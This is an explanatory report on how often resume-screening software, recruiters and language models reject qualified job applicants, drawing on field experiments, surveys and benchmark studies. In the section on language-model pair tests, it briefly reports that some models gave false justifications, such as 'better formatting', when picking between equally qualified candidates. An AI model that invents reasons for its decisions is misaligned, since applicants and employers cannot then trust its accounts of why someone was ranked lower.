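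AWS's main promise is consistency, which concerns reliability rather than validity. *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) advertises that the product will "score candidates consistently", and AWS promises in the FAQs to apply the same criteria to the first candidate and the thousandth. AWS also says it designed the assessments to predict job success, but it doesn't publish how well they do so or how many good candidates receive low scores.

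## How often are qualified applicants rejected, and do human recruiters do better?

AWS, Amazon and the makers of language models publish no false rejection rates for resume screening. An employer can't look up its own rate either, because its records show how interviewed applicants did in the interview and how hired applicants did on the job, but not how the others would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An applicant gets a label such as "passed" or "good employee" only if the decision being checked was to interview or hire them.

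In the imaginary example above, the employer can see that 350 of the 1,000 applications it read came from qualified people. To calculate the false rejection rate, it also needs to know how many of the 9,000 applications it didn't read came from qualified people. Its records would be the same whether that number were 10, 150 or 1,500, but the false rejection rate would be 3%, 30% or 81%, respectively.

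Data on applicants becomes scarcer at each later stage of hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) has performance ratings and promotion data for only a small subset of the people hired by the Fortune 500 company it studied. Most research on screening therefore counts applicants as "qualified" if they passed an interview or got an offer, and interviewers make mistakes too.

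Testing a tool against past hiring decisions doesn't reliably show how often it rejects qualified applicants. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a company that trained its software on several hundred thousand old applications. The company counted applications that had led to an offer as successes and all others as failures, including those from people who were never interviewed. When a tool is tested on such data, repeating a past mistaken rejection counts as a correct prediction.

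### What employers believe

Researchers and vendors have often asked employers instead. *Hidden Workers* reports the best-known figure, that 88% of employers said their process screened out qualified high-skill candidates. This measures how many employers think it happens, not how often it happens to applicants. An employer that rejects one qualified applicant in a thousand could truthfully say yes, and so could one that rejects half of them. The answers also cover the whole process, including requirements that the employers wrote themselves.

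Her Agenda's *AI Is Filtering Out Top Candidates In Hiring, Recruiters Admit* (2026) reports on a newer survey, in which the British job site CV-Library asked nearly 500 recruiters and 1,100 candidates specifically about AI. Of the recruiters, 83% used AI in hiring and 28% relied on it to screen applications. But 35% said AI had led to missed talent, and 27% believed strong candidates were being filtered out before they reached an interview.

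If these percentages all refer to the same recruiters, at least a fifth of those who said AI had led to missed talent didn't use it for screening. They may have been thinking of other uses of AI or of other people's tools. Even those who did use it for screening would normally learn of a missed candidate only by chance, so their answers are mostly opinion. The word "admit" in the headline is too strong, because recruiters can rarely observe the filtering.

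Applicants know even less. In the same survey, 53% of job seekers believed that AI had rejected them without a person reading their CV. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports on a survey by the recruiting platform Greenhouse of 2,832 job seekers in five countries. Depending on the country, 81% to 86% had been rejected in the past year without speaking to anyone at the company. When an opening attracts more than 200 applications, nearly all applicants, qualified or not, will be rejected this way.

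### Checking the rejected pile

An employer could get better evidence by drawing applications at random from the rejected pile and having somebody read them. Suppose the employer in the example re-reads 300 of the 9,000 and finds nobody qualified. The result sounds reassuring. But if 1% of the pile were qualified, the chance of drawing 300 unqualified people in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the employer can't rule out a share of up to about 1%. (The shortcut is to divide three by the number of applications checked.)

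One percent of 9,000 is 90 people. Adding the 350 qualified applicants the tool passed would make 440, so the false rejection rate could still be as high as 20%.

In the example, the tool rejected 150 qualified people, so a sample of 300 rejected applications would contain about five of them. If the reader found five, the whole pile could plausibly hold about 50 to 350 qualified people, which gives a false rejection rate between 12% and 50%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the reader would have to check about 1,400 rejected applications without finding a qualified person. At one minute each, that is about three days' work, which a large employer could easily spare.

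The harder problem is that the reader has to recognize a qualified applicant. If the reader notices only six in ten, there could still be about 150 qualified people in the pile when a sample of 300 turns up none, so the employer can't rule out that the tool rejects 30% of qualified applicants, which is its actual rate. A reader who also wrongly approves 5% of unqualified applicants would pick out about 15 of them in the sample, along with perhaps three people who are qualified.

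Interviewing the sampled applicants is better than only having a second reader review their resumes, because the employer learns how they perform. Preferably, the interviewers don't know which candidates the tool rejected. But 300 half-hour interviews take 150 hours, and nearly all of the people interviewed will be unqualified. Interviewing more of those who scored just below the threshold would find more qualified applicants in the same time, as long as the employer corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards.

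### How well recruiters judge resumes

Another way to test a tool is to compare its choices with those of recruiters. This avoids the expense of interviews, but it measures false rejections only if the recruiters are right. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on AI in recruitment, warn against automatically treating human agreement as the truth about an applicant.

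Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, asked 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 engineers' resumes each, for a total of nearly 2,200 judgments. The engineers had all taken mock technical interviews on interviewing.io, the platform Lerner runs, so the researchers knew who had passed. The recruiters earned extra money for accurate predictions. Their yes-or-no decisions matched the result of the engineer's first mock interview 55% of the time.

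Recruiters' estimates of each engineer's chances were even less useful. The engineers they gave a 0–5% chance of passing had passed 47% of the time, and those they gave a 95–100% chance had passed 64% of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the recruiters' own false rejection rate. The recruiters said yes to 62% of candidates and judged 55% of all candidates correctly. If the overall pass rate was between 47% and 64%, they rejected about 32% to 37% of the engineers who had passed. Rejecting the same number of people at random would have turned away 38% of those engineers.

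The recruiters also often disagreed with one another. Two recruiters who saw the same resume gave the same answer 64% of the time. Two people who each said yes at random to 62% of resumes would agree 53% of the time, so most of the recruiters' agreement could be chance. The recruiters' estimates for the same candidate differed by 41 percentage points on average.

Lerner's company has an interest in these results because it helps engineers prove themselves by means other than a resume. The engineers had also chosen to use the platform. One mock interview is a noisy measure, so some of the recruiters' apparent errors may have been the interviewers'. Still, the recruiters had a job title to judge against, a financial incentive and no backlog of thousands of resumes, so conditions in a real recruiting office are probably worse. The recruiters in the study spent a median of 31 seconds on each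 resume. Judgments that took more than 45 seconds tended to be more accurate, but the researchers didn't assign the reading times, so this doesn't prove that slowing down helps.

Older and smaller studies also suggest that people judge resumes inconsistently. About ten years earlier, Lerner had asked recruiters, engineers and hiring managers to judge resumes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. FMJ's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes* (2024) describes a test in which Kickresume, a company that sells resume software, had six recruiters match resumes with job ads. The company showed them the same resumes twice without telling them, and they sometimes changed their minds. The company's AI was about as consistent as they were.

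Recruiters now also reject qualified people because their applications look fake. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports Greenhouse's finding that 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believe they have turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. The headline of *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) gives the figure as 90% of recruiters. Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, according to *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026).

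This is again a share of employers, not applicants, so it doesn't show how often the mistake happens. But the mistake is easy to make. In Greenhouse's survey, 77% to 87% of job seekers, depending on the country, had used AI in their search. If most real applicants use AI, signs of AI in the text are poor evidence that an applicant is fake.

### Software that chose whom to interview

The best evidence on whether software does better comes from experiments that interview people whom recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill ran one at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on four years of past applications to predict who would get an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged those with at least a 10% chance of an offer, about 800 people in a year. The company's system randomly chose about half of them to get an interview automatically,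 and the rest went through the usual screening by recruiters. Neither the recruiters nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

In the group that went through normal screening, the recruiters chose about half for an interview, and a fifth withdrew. The recruiters rejected the other 30%, mostly for lack of qualifications. Because the automatic interviews included similar candidates, Cowgill could estimate that 37% of those rejected would have passed. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters had chosen. Those who got offers were also more likely to accept, and once hired, they added and deleted more lines of code per day. The company didn't reward programmers for this, but it is a crude measure of good work.

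The recruiters appear to have rejected between 40% and 50% of the qualified applicants whom the model flagged. Of every 100 flagged applicants, the recruiters rejected about 11 who would have passed the interview and chose roughly 12 to 16 who did pass. (The range depends on whether the 14% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points.) Cowgill also found that adding the recruiters' ratings of flagged candidates to the model's score did not improve predictions of who would pass.

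But the company used the model only to grant interviews. Everyone below the 10% mark still went to a recruiter, and about 70% of the people the company hired from this pool came from below the mark. The model was useful for finding people whom recruiters had overlooked, but if the company had used it to reject everyone below the mark, it would have lost most of its actual hires. Cowgill's paper is a March 2020 draft that covers one job at one location, and some of its comparisons with candidates whom only the recruiters chose still contain placeholders.

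Li and colleagues used the company's existing records instead of running an experiment. They built two algorithms and estimated whom each would have chosen for first interviews in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The first, a conventional model, picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The second gives extra credit to applicants whose chances it predicts with less certainty. An employer that interviews some of these applicants learns how people like them perform, which gradually fills the gap in its records.

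The researchers estimated that 32% of the applicants selected by the conventional model would be hired, and 27% of those selected by the exploring one, compared with 10% of those selected by the recruiters. They had outcomes only for people the company had really interviewed, so they got around the missing labels in three ways:

- They looked only at people who had been interviewed. Those with high scores from the algorithms were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' own preferences had almost no relationship with the outcome.
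- They estimated how rejected applicants would have done from interviewed applicants with similar resumes. This is where the 32%, 27% and 10% come from. The method fails if recruiters act on something that the data doesn't contain, but the recruiters saw little beyond the resume and never met the applicants.
- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants to resume screeners at random, and that some screeners were stricter than others. If strict screeners were good judges, the few people they let through should have done better. They did no better than the people whom lenient screeners chose.

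These hire rates also set an upper limit on how well the recruiters could have done. If the conventional model and the recruiters interview the same number of people, the model finds 3.2 times as many hireable applicants. Even if the model found all of them, the recruiters would have found less than a third, a false rejection rate of at least 69%. This assumes that the estimates are right and that the company would have had jobs for all the extra people. The model's own false rejection rate is unknown, because it could miss many hireable applicants and still find three times as many as the recruiters.

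The algorithms never chose a real interviewee, and whether an applicant was hired mostly reflects what the company's interviewers liked. The researchers had performance ratings for a few employees, and these fit their models' predictions better than those of a model built to copy the recruiters, which they call suggestive evidence.

### Interviews by AI

Two other field experiments tested software that collects new information about applicants in interviews instead of analyzing their resumes. They are relevant to resume screening because they show how much a resume leaves out.

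*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with the recruiting platform micro1, where two of the four researchers also have positions. Candidates talk for 30 to 40 minutes with an AI interviewer, which asks follow-up questions and writes a report for the recruiter. In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 completed the interview. The researchers randomly split those who completed it between two sets of recruiters. One set saw each candidate's resume and a keyword-based match score, and the other also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager who didn't know which set had chosen a candidate then interviewed everyone on the shortlists.

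Of the candidates recruiters chose with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from resumes and match scores alone. The difference of 17.5 points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. (The World Economic Forum article that promotes micro1's product gave earlier figures of 53% and 29%.) A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one junior job, found a difference of 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, so the plausible range includes zero.

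Recruiters with the report chose people with weaker match scores than the other recruiters did. This suggests that the match score had been leading recruiters to overlook some good candidates. Some resumes also overstate people's abilities. In the second experiment, the AI found no sign of at least one required skill in about 21% of interviewed candidates who had listed it. An independent expert who checked 60 of the recorded interviews agreed with 96% of such judgments. Candidates who overstate their skills can take interview slots from people who described theirs honestly.

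The experiment also gives a rough idea of how poorly resumes predict interview results for junior candidates. The researchers trained models on the platform's past data to predict who would pass the final interview. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who passed above a random person who failed. Random guessing scores 0.5. Models using resumes and other conventional data scored 0.62 for junior candidates and 0.78 for more senior ones. With the interview report, they scored 0.79 and 0.86.

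These figures don't account for the 75% of invited applicants who never completed the interview. Resume quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, so the dropouts looked about as good on paper as everyone else. An employer that makes the interview compulsory loses these applicants just as if software had rejected them.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) measured how many applicants dropped out at different hiring steps. They advertised three real jobs (programmer, web designer and content creator) on behalf of an organization and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those asked only to confirm that they were still interested, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live video interview, 68% took part, but only 40% of those asked to record their answers alone completed the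 interview. Among the 10% of applicants with the best resume scores, 92% confirmed their interest but only 44% completed the recorded interview. Telling applicants that an AI would judge their answers made little difference.

The researchers then compared three sets of scores. A commercial AI tool scored transcripts of the recorded interviews, and four professional recruiters scored the same interviews by the same criteria. A commercial resume-screening tool scored each resume from 0 to 100 against the job description. Nobody lost their place because of a resume score, so this experiment largely avoids the selective labels problem. A year later, the researchers searched LinkedIn for the applicants and found about 80% of those who had completed an interview.

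The table shows how much more likely each outcome was for an applicant whose score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to the top sixth.

| Score | New job or role | From unemployed to employed | Senior job title |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score for the interview | +7.2 points | +7.9 points | +6.1 points |
| Recruiters' score for the interview | +3.9 points | +1.2 points* | −1.2 points* |
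| Resume tool's score | +4.3 points | +5.4 points | −0.3 points* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The AI's interview score was the best predictor of all three, although its lead over the recruiters for new jobs is only weakly significant. But none of the scores predicted much. The AI's score accounted for about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the other two scores for less than 1% each. This is partly because finding a job depends on luck, location and how hard somebody looks, and because LinkedIn profiles are often out of date. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same interview software, so other employers may use it too. If they do, the AI's score would partly be predicting its own later decisions.

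Avery and colleagues also looked for reasons why the recruiters did worse. The recruiters' scores for the first question were closely related to their scores for all the later ones (correlations above 0.8, against 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI). They seem to have formed an impression early and kept to it. In Greenhouse's survey, 32% of job seekers complained that their last human interviewer had decided on first impressions. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the day and became less predictive toward evening, and nearly half fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale.

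Still, when all four recruiters scored the same 100 interviews, their ratings correlated at 0.66. By the square-root rule, ratings that consistent could correlate with later success at up to 0.81, but their actual correlation with finding a new job was about 0.08. Getting recruiters to agree more would therefore do little on its own to improve their predictions.

### Are these the tools that employers buy?

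In these studies, recruiters reading resumes rejected between a third and more than two-thirds of the people who would have passed an interview or been hired. The studies define "qualified" differently, and the share also depends on how many people an employer can interview. If 500 qualified people apply for 100 interview slots, even a perfect judge has to reject 80% of them. When researchers compared recruiters and software directly, the software usually did better, using ordinary methods. Lerner and Bergman, for example, trained two standard models on a handful of facts about each engineer, and both predicted interview results more accurately than the recruiters had. An employer that replaces its screening tool with recruiters skimming resumes therefore has little reason to expect fewer false rejections.

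This doesn't justify letting software reject applicants by itself. If Cowgill's model had been used that way, the company would have lost most of its hires, and Zhao and Wei found that none of the 40 works they reviewed shows that software can safely make final employment decisions.

The tools in these studies also differ from many on the market. The companies studied by Cowgill and by Li and colleagues each had large files of past applications and interview results for particular jobs. Small employers don't have such files, and the developer of a general product can't know customers' interview results unless they share them. Lerner, writing for interviewing.io and not for the research team, argues that most recruiting AI instead matches key words, copies recruiters' preferences or runs on top of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. The AI interviews take at least 30 minutes, and many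 applicants won't spend that long on them.

The commercial resume tool in the Monash experiment is the closest to what employers buy. Its scores predicted who found a new job about as well as the recruiters' interview scores did, but they were unrelated to seniority. The experiment used one product on three kinds of job, and the researchers don't report how many good applicants the tool would have rejected at any given threshold.

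None of the experiments tested the newest kind of tool, a language model that scores resumes according to written instructions. Researchers have mostly tested those models on resumes they constructed themselves, so they know what the right answer should be but have no real applicants whose job performance they could track.

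## Why do filters and trained classifiers reject qualified people?

Many employers still screen resumes with parsers, fixed rules and trained classifiers, none of which needs a language model. These systems can reject a qualified applicant when they extract the text, apply a rule, compute a score or cut the list to a length recruiters can manage.

### Mistakes in extracting the text

A PDF file records where each word sits on the page, but often not which column it belongs to. Some extraction software sorts the words by position, which merges lines from both columns. If the left column of a resume lists skills and the right column lists jobs, one line of the output might be "Excel, SAP Payroll manager, Hart Ltd". Other programs group the words into blocks first, or use the order in which the design program saved them, which usually keeps the columns apart.

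About 20% of resumes have columns, according to *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Textkernel, which sells parsers, estimates at least 15%.

*What Happens to a Two-Column Resume When a Machine Reads It* reports 357 tests by Enhancv, which sells a resume builder. Enhancv put three resumes into 17 templates and ran each version through seven extraction tools. Nearly all the words came through in every layout, but sometimes in the wrong order. With the worst method, the sections of a resume stayed intact 60% of the time in one column and 35% in two. With another method, the difference was only about one percentage point. Language models could repair most of the scrambled text, but in a test of only ten resumes they recovered 83% of employer names, compared with 100% from clean text. Enhancv concludes that two columns are safe. Its unfavorable results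 are more convincing than that conclusion, because two-thirds of the resumes its customers download have more than one column.

Zhu and colleagues measured parser errors on 100 real resumes from the HR system of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Bello, a commercial parser, correctly recovered about 75% of the fields. When it had matched an entry to the right job or degree, it got 92% of dates right, 89% of names such as employers and job titles, and 54% of long descriptions. The researchers' own system recovered 96% of the fields, but they had trained it on 15,500 other resumes, mostly from the same source, so other employers might see a smaller improvement.

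A resume with three jobs has six dates. If a system read 92% of dates correctly and its errors were independent, the chance of getting all six right would be 0.92⁶, or about 61%. In practice, errors probably cluster in the resumes with the most unusual layouts, so fewer applicants would have a wrong date, but those applicants would tend to have several.

Some mistakes come from the resumes themselves, because even careful readers can disagree about what a resume says. Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract job histories from resumes held by the Flemish public employment service in *JobHop v2*. They scored the models on 200 resumes against three answer keys, one written by people and two that an AI model had revised or written. The best model scored between 83.9 and 88.0 out of 100, with partial credit for near misses. The answer keys agreed with one another only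 slightly better, at 86.6 to 89.1. The employment service had masked names and rare words, which made the task harder than usual.

Staff can correct an extraction error if they notice it. Greenhouse's *Why didn't the candidate's resume import correctly?* tells customers to enter a resume manually if it doesn't import correctly from an email, and Lever's *Understanding Resume Parsing* gives similar advice about missing fields. The drug company Roche warns applicants in its *Resume Parsing FAQ* that some systems drop headers and footers, but says its recruiters review each applicant and the attached CV.

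A parsing error that records wrong information may be harder to notice than one that leaves a record blank. Santa Clara University's *Common ATS Resume Formatting Mistakes* warns that tracking systems often calculate the length of a job from its dates. Suppose an accountant worked at one firm from March 2019 to June 2024 and started at the next in July 2024. If the parser takes the first job's end date from the neighboring column and records June 2021, the accountant appears to have been out of work for three years. A filter for gaps of more than six months, which nearly half of the employers in *Hidden Workers* used, would then reject the application, and checking the filter would not reveal the parser's error.

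### Rules that stand in for skills

*The Technological Rejection* (Islam, 2026), published in December by the recruiting news site ERE, describes a faulty keyword filter that "reportedly" rejected a hiring manager from an opening on his own team. The anecdote began online and appears to be the same one as in ERE's *Who's Really Rejecting Your Resume?* (2024), which quotes a Reddit comment.

In that comment, a technical manager wrote that the human resources department had found nobody for a position in three months. The manager submitted a modified version of their own CV under a fake name, and the system rejected it. The department was filtering for AngularJS, an older framework for building web applications, while the team wanted people who knew Angular, its successor. The manager wrote that the company then fired half of the department. Someone claiming to be the recruiter responsible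 later wrote, in a post since deleted, that they had used the wrong keyword deliberately because the manager had become impossible to deal with. ERE did not verify either account. IBTimes UK's *'Lazy and Mediocre' HR Team Fired After Manager's Own CV Gets Auto-Rejected* described the fired half of the department as "an entire HR team".

The story suggests a useful test whether or not it is true. The manager knew the applicant was qualified, which an employer can almost never know about a rejected stranger. Any employer could submit the resumes of a few good employees under invented names whenever it changes a filter. This would catch a wrong keyword within a day, though it would reveal little about qualified people whose resumes look different from the staff's.

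Rules can also reject qualified people even when nobody has made a typing error. A hospital can't legally employ a nurse without a license, so a rule requiring one rejects hardly any qualified people. But employers often use a degree or years of experience as a proxy for a skill, and these rules reject everyone who has the skill but not the degree or the years. A commenter on Gartner's *What hurts the most during your job hunt?* applied to a company in Dubai on a day when its automatic rejection wasn't working. The commenter had passed the third interview and was waiting for an offer when the company told them that the number of years they had entered should have ruled them out.

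Software can also treat a preference as a requirement. In a first-person account on Sarkariforms, an IT worker with 17 years of experience describes being rejected immediately for a service desk job. The ad said that a bachelor's degree, which the worker didn't have, was "preferred but not required". The degree may not have been the reason, but a recruiter could cause this kind of rejection by mistakenly marking the degree as required when setting up the filter.

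Keyword rules can miss abbreviations as well as synonyms, and each added required term makes them more likely to miss someone who used different words. Santa Clara University warns that some applicant tracking systems may not connect an acronym with the full term, so it advises students to write both, as in "Search Engine Optimization (SEO)".

These losses add up when an applicant must satisfy every rule. Suppose an employer sets five rules, each of which wrongly excludes 5% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the rules together reject about 23% of qualified applicants (1 − 0.95^5). With 500 qualified applicants, that is 113 people rejected before any software computes a score. Ten such rules would reject 40%. An employer that checked each rule separately would find a 5% error rate, which may seem tolerable.

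Errors from different rules are seldom independent. If five rules each wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants, the total loss is 5% when the same people fail all five and 25% when nobody fails more than one. Someone returning to work after years of caring for a parent could fail a rule about gaps, another about recent experience and a third about current software. Such overlap lowers the total loss but concentrates it on people with similar histories.

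The employer could instead let applicants miss one of the five rules. Under the same assumption of independence, only about 2% of qualified applicants would fail two or more. More unqualified people would also get through, so recruiters would have more to read.

### Learning from past hires

A trained classifier avoids hand-written rules, but most employers can train one only on their own past decisions. Imagine an insurer that trains a classifier on old applications for a claims-handling job, including these two groups:

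| Previous work | Applied | Interviewed | Hired | Hired, of all applicants | Hired, of those interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims or call center | 400 | 160 | 80 | 20% | 50% |
| Nursing | 50 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 50% |

Nurses know medical terms and are used to dealing with upset people, so some of them might be very good at handling claims. The two nurses the insurer interviewed did as well as the other interviewees, although two is too few to prove much. But if the label is "hired or not", the 48 nurses the insurer didn't interview count as failures. The classifier gives a typical nurse a 2% chance of being hired and a typical call center worker a 20% chance. With a threshold of 10%, the software rejects all the nurses.

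If half of the next 50 nurses could do the job, the insurer would reject 25 qualified people. It would also stop interviewing nurses, so it would never collect the data that could correct the score. The exploring algorithm that Li and colleagues tested is meant to prevent this.

A classifier trained on past decisions can still find good applicants whom recruiters rejected, as the one in Cowgill's experiment did with engineers. This may depend on the kind of mistake the recruiters made. If a tired recruiter skips good applicants more or less at random, the errors fall on every sort of resume and tend to average out over thousands of applications. If recruiters consistently skip nurses, the classifier learns to skip them too. A classifier may therefore help a conventional applicant whom a busy recruiter overlooked, but not an unusual one whom every recruiter would overlook.

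Classifiers can also reject qualified people because their careers are very rare. Developers often drop terms that occur in only a few resumes, or reduce their influence on the score, because a model fitted to one or two cases mostly learns coincidences. If a former submarine sonar operator applies to the insurer, the classifier may have no usable information about that work and score the applicant much like somebody with an empty work history.

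Some developers train on an employer's current staff instead, as the vendor pymetrics did with its assessment games. College Recruiter's *Stop gaslighting job seekers* (2026), an opinion piece that cites no evidence for the claim, describes hiring platforms such as Eightfold as comparing applicants with a company's "high performers". Such data contains nobody the company turned down. If every current employee has a degree, the data can't show how someone without one would do. If the developer compares the staff with people outside the company, anything the staff have in common, such as having attended a local university, can look like a qualification. Amazon's abandoned engine similarly learned men's vocabulary from resumes that came mostly from men.

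### Cutting the list to what recruiters can read

A threshold can reject qualified people even if every score is sensible, because employers often set it according to how many resumes their recruiters have time to read. According to HCAMag's *What's the real cause of candidate rejections?*, recruiters interviewed by Enhancv said entry-level and administrative openings attract 400 to 600 applications on average, and tech and engineering jobs more than 2,000 before screening begins. These figures are well above Greenhouse's average of around 254. The recruiters also said they stop reading once they have a strong shortlist. A qualified person may therefore never be considered if recruiters read in order of arrival and the person applies late, or if they read in order of score and the software underrates the person.

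Suppose recruiters can read 100 applications for a job. If 500 people apply, recruiters read the top 20%, including the application of a candidate who scores higher than 90% of the others. If 2,000 similar people apply, recruiters read only the top 5%, and the same candidate is rejected with the same score.

Even unqualified applicants can push out qualified ones, and how many they push out depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose 60 of the 500 applicants are qualified. With perfect scores, recruiters would see all 60, however many unqualified people applied. Suppose instead that scores in each group follow a bell curve and that qualified people score one standard deviation higher on average. The tool would then be about as accurate as the resume-based models for senior candidates in the micro1 experiments. The top 100 would include about 30 of the 60 qualified applicants, a false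 rejection rate of 50%. If another 1,500 unqualified people applied, perhaps using a program that sends out applications automatically, the top 100 would include only about 14 of the 60, and the false rejection rate would rise to 76%.

An employer can reduce this loss by giving recruiters more time or improving the scores. It can also shrink the pile with another knockout rule, which is cheaper but brings back the errors described above.

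### Do tracking systems reject most resumes?

Recruiters and vendors dispute the claim, often repeated to job seekers, that applicant tracking systems automatically reject most resumes. According to Emexmag, 92% of the 25 US recruiters Enhancv interviewed said their systems don't auto-reject resumes. HCAMag reports Enhancv's conclusion that the difficulty for applicants is the number of applications, not the software.

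The survey is too small to settle the question. Even if its 25 recruiters were a random sample, 23 of them saying no means that the share of all recruiters whose systems reject people could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Enhancv also reports that 25 US recruiters, asked what triggers automatic rejection, most often named systems set up to disqualify people on specific criteria, and missing keywords. Perhaps many of them didn't count rejection under a rule written by a person as rejection by the system.

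Jay Miller, who runs the recruiting firm Uplink, called the claim a "Zombie Lie" in a post that ERE quoted. Miller wrote that a rejected applicant had probably been turned down by a person who viewed the resume, failed a knockout question, or been turned down by a person who didn't view the resume. But in the last two cases nobody read the resume, which is what most applicants are complaining about.

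College Recruiter argues the opposite. If software ranks 500 people and the recruiter looks at only the top 20, it says, "ranking is rejection", whoever officially makes the decision. Rod Samra, a former US Department of Labor investigator who has audited hundreds of these systems, said in Business Insider's *A former US Department of Labor investigator explains why your résumé may…* that "there is often no human intervention". Samra has seen many more systems than most recruiters have, but an investigator may be more likely to see the troubled ones, and "often" is imprecise.

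Neither side has counted how many resumes software rejects. In the survey that Bramwell reported, about a quarter of hiring managers said that AI could reject candidates. That contradicts the idea that software never rejects anyone, but it doesn't support the claim that software rejects most resumes. Most rejected applicants probably lose out because too many people applied, and quite possibly nobody read their resumes.

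Applicants sometimes try to tell from the timing of a rejection how the decision was made. A rejection that arrives within minutes, late at night, is fairly good evidence of an automatic rule. A slower one doesn't show that a person was involved, because employers can delay the message. ERE suggested holding rejections for some hours and sending them only during business hours, to make it look as if a human made the decision.

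## Can language models pick the better applicant, and do so consistently?

A language model that screens resumes should avoid some of the mistakes that keyword rules and trained classifiers make, because it isn't tied to exact wording or to an employer's past decisions. But it may still rank a weaker applicant above a stronger one, or score the same resume differently the second time. Most tests of these models use resumes that researchers wrote so that one applicant would be better than another.

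### Pairs with a known better applicant

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 186 job descriptions that employers had posted through Greenhouse, for 25 job titles such as product designer and data engineer. With the help of language models, they sorted each description's qualifications into required and preferred, and wrote a base resume that met every requirement but had no preferred qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three randomly chosen requirements, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications. In any pair of these resumes, the better applicant has every relevant qualification the other has, plus at least one more.

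Nine models compared the pairs, with the two resumes in random order. A model could pick either applicant or decline to choose. The researchers measured criterion validity, the share of pairs in which the model picked the better applicant:

criterion validity = (1/N) × Σ 1[the model picks the better applicant in pair i]

N is the number of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false. Declining to choose counts as a failure. A coin toss scores about 0.5 because it always produces a choice.

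| Differing qualifications | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.1 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.87–0.93 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Two | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.74–0.90 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Three | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.76–0.88 |

Where a cell has two figures, the lower is for resumes that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and the higher is for resumes that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. The best models almost always detected a difference of three qualifications, but a difference of one was harder for all of them. Castleman and colleagues suspect that such small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs.

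A criterion validity of 0.83 doesn't mean that GPT-5 would reject 17% of qualified applicants. In some pairs both applicants meet every requirement, so the one who loses is still qualified. The applicants in each pair are also nearly identical, while most real applicants differ much more. In most of its failures, GPT-5 refused to choose.

### When a model declines to choose

For the median model, 93% of failures were refusals and only 7% were picks of the weaker applicant, so some low scores look worse than they are. GPT-4o mini scored 0.50 on the hardest pairs. If its usual split between refusals and wrong picks holds for those pairs, it declined to choose in about 46% of them and picked the weaker applicant in about 4%. That would make it right more than nine times in ten when it did choose, far better than random guessing. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the exception, because 65%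 of its failures were wrong picks.

Castleman and colleagues argue that models should refuse to choose rather than guess when a wrong guess could lose somebody a job. A refusal protects applicants if the employer has arranged for a person to look at the pair. But many systems have to choose. If a recruiter reads only 50 applications, for example, the software has to rank one applicant fiftieth and another fifty-first.

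If the screening software breaks ties at random when a model refuses to choose, the better applicant loses half of those ties. On the harder set of pairs, where the applicants differed in only one way, GPT-5 failed 17% of the time, which would be about 15 points of refusals and 2 points of wrong picks. With random tie-breaking, it would place the weaker applicant first in about 9% of pairs, and GPT-4o mini would do so in about 27%. Breaking ties by time of arrival would be less random but no fairer, since the better applicant would lose every tie in which they applied later.

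A model should decline to choose when two applicants are equally qualified. The researchers tested this with reworded copies of the same resume with different names or other demographic signals. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined to choose in 98% of these pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%. Some models gave false reasons for choosing between equals, such as "better formatting" when the two resumes looked much the same. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that the direction of racial disparities has changed between model generations.

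A model can also do well on pairs of equally qualified applicants because it is reluctant to choose. Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose in 96% of the equal pairs for software engineering, but also in 26% of the pairs in which one applicant was better. An employer that tested it only on equal pairs would miss those failures.

### Why scores fell on real resumes

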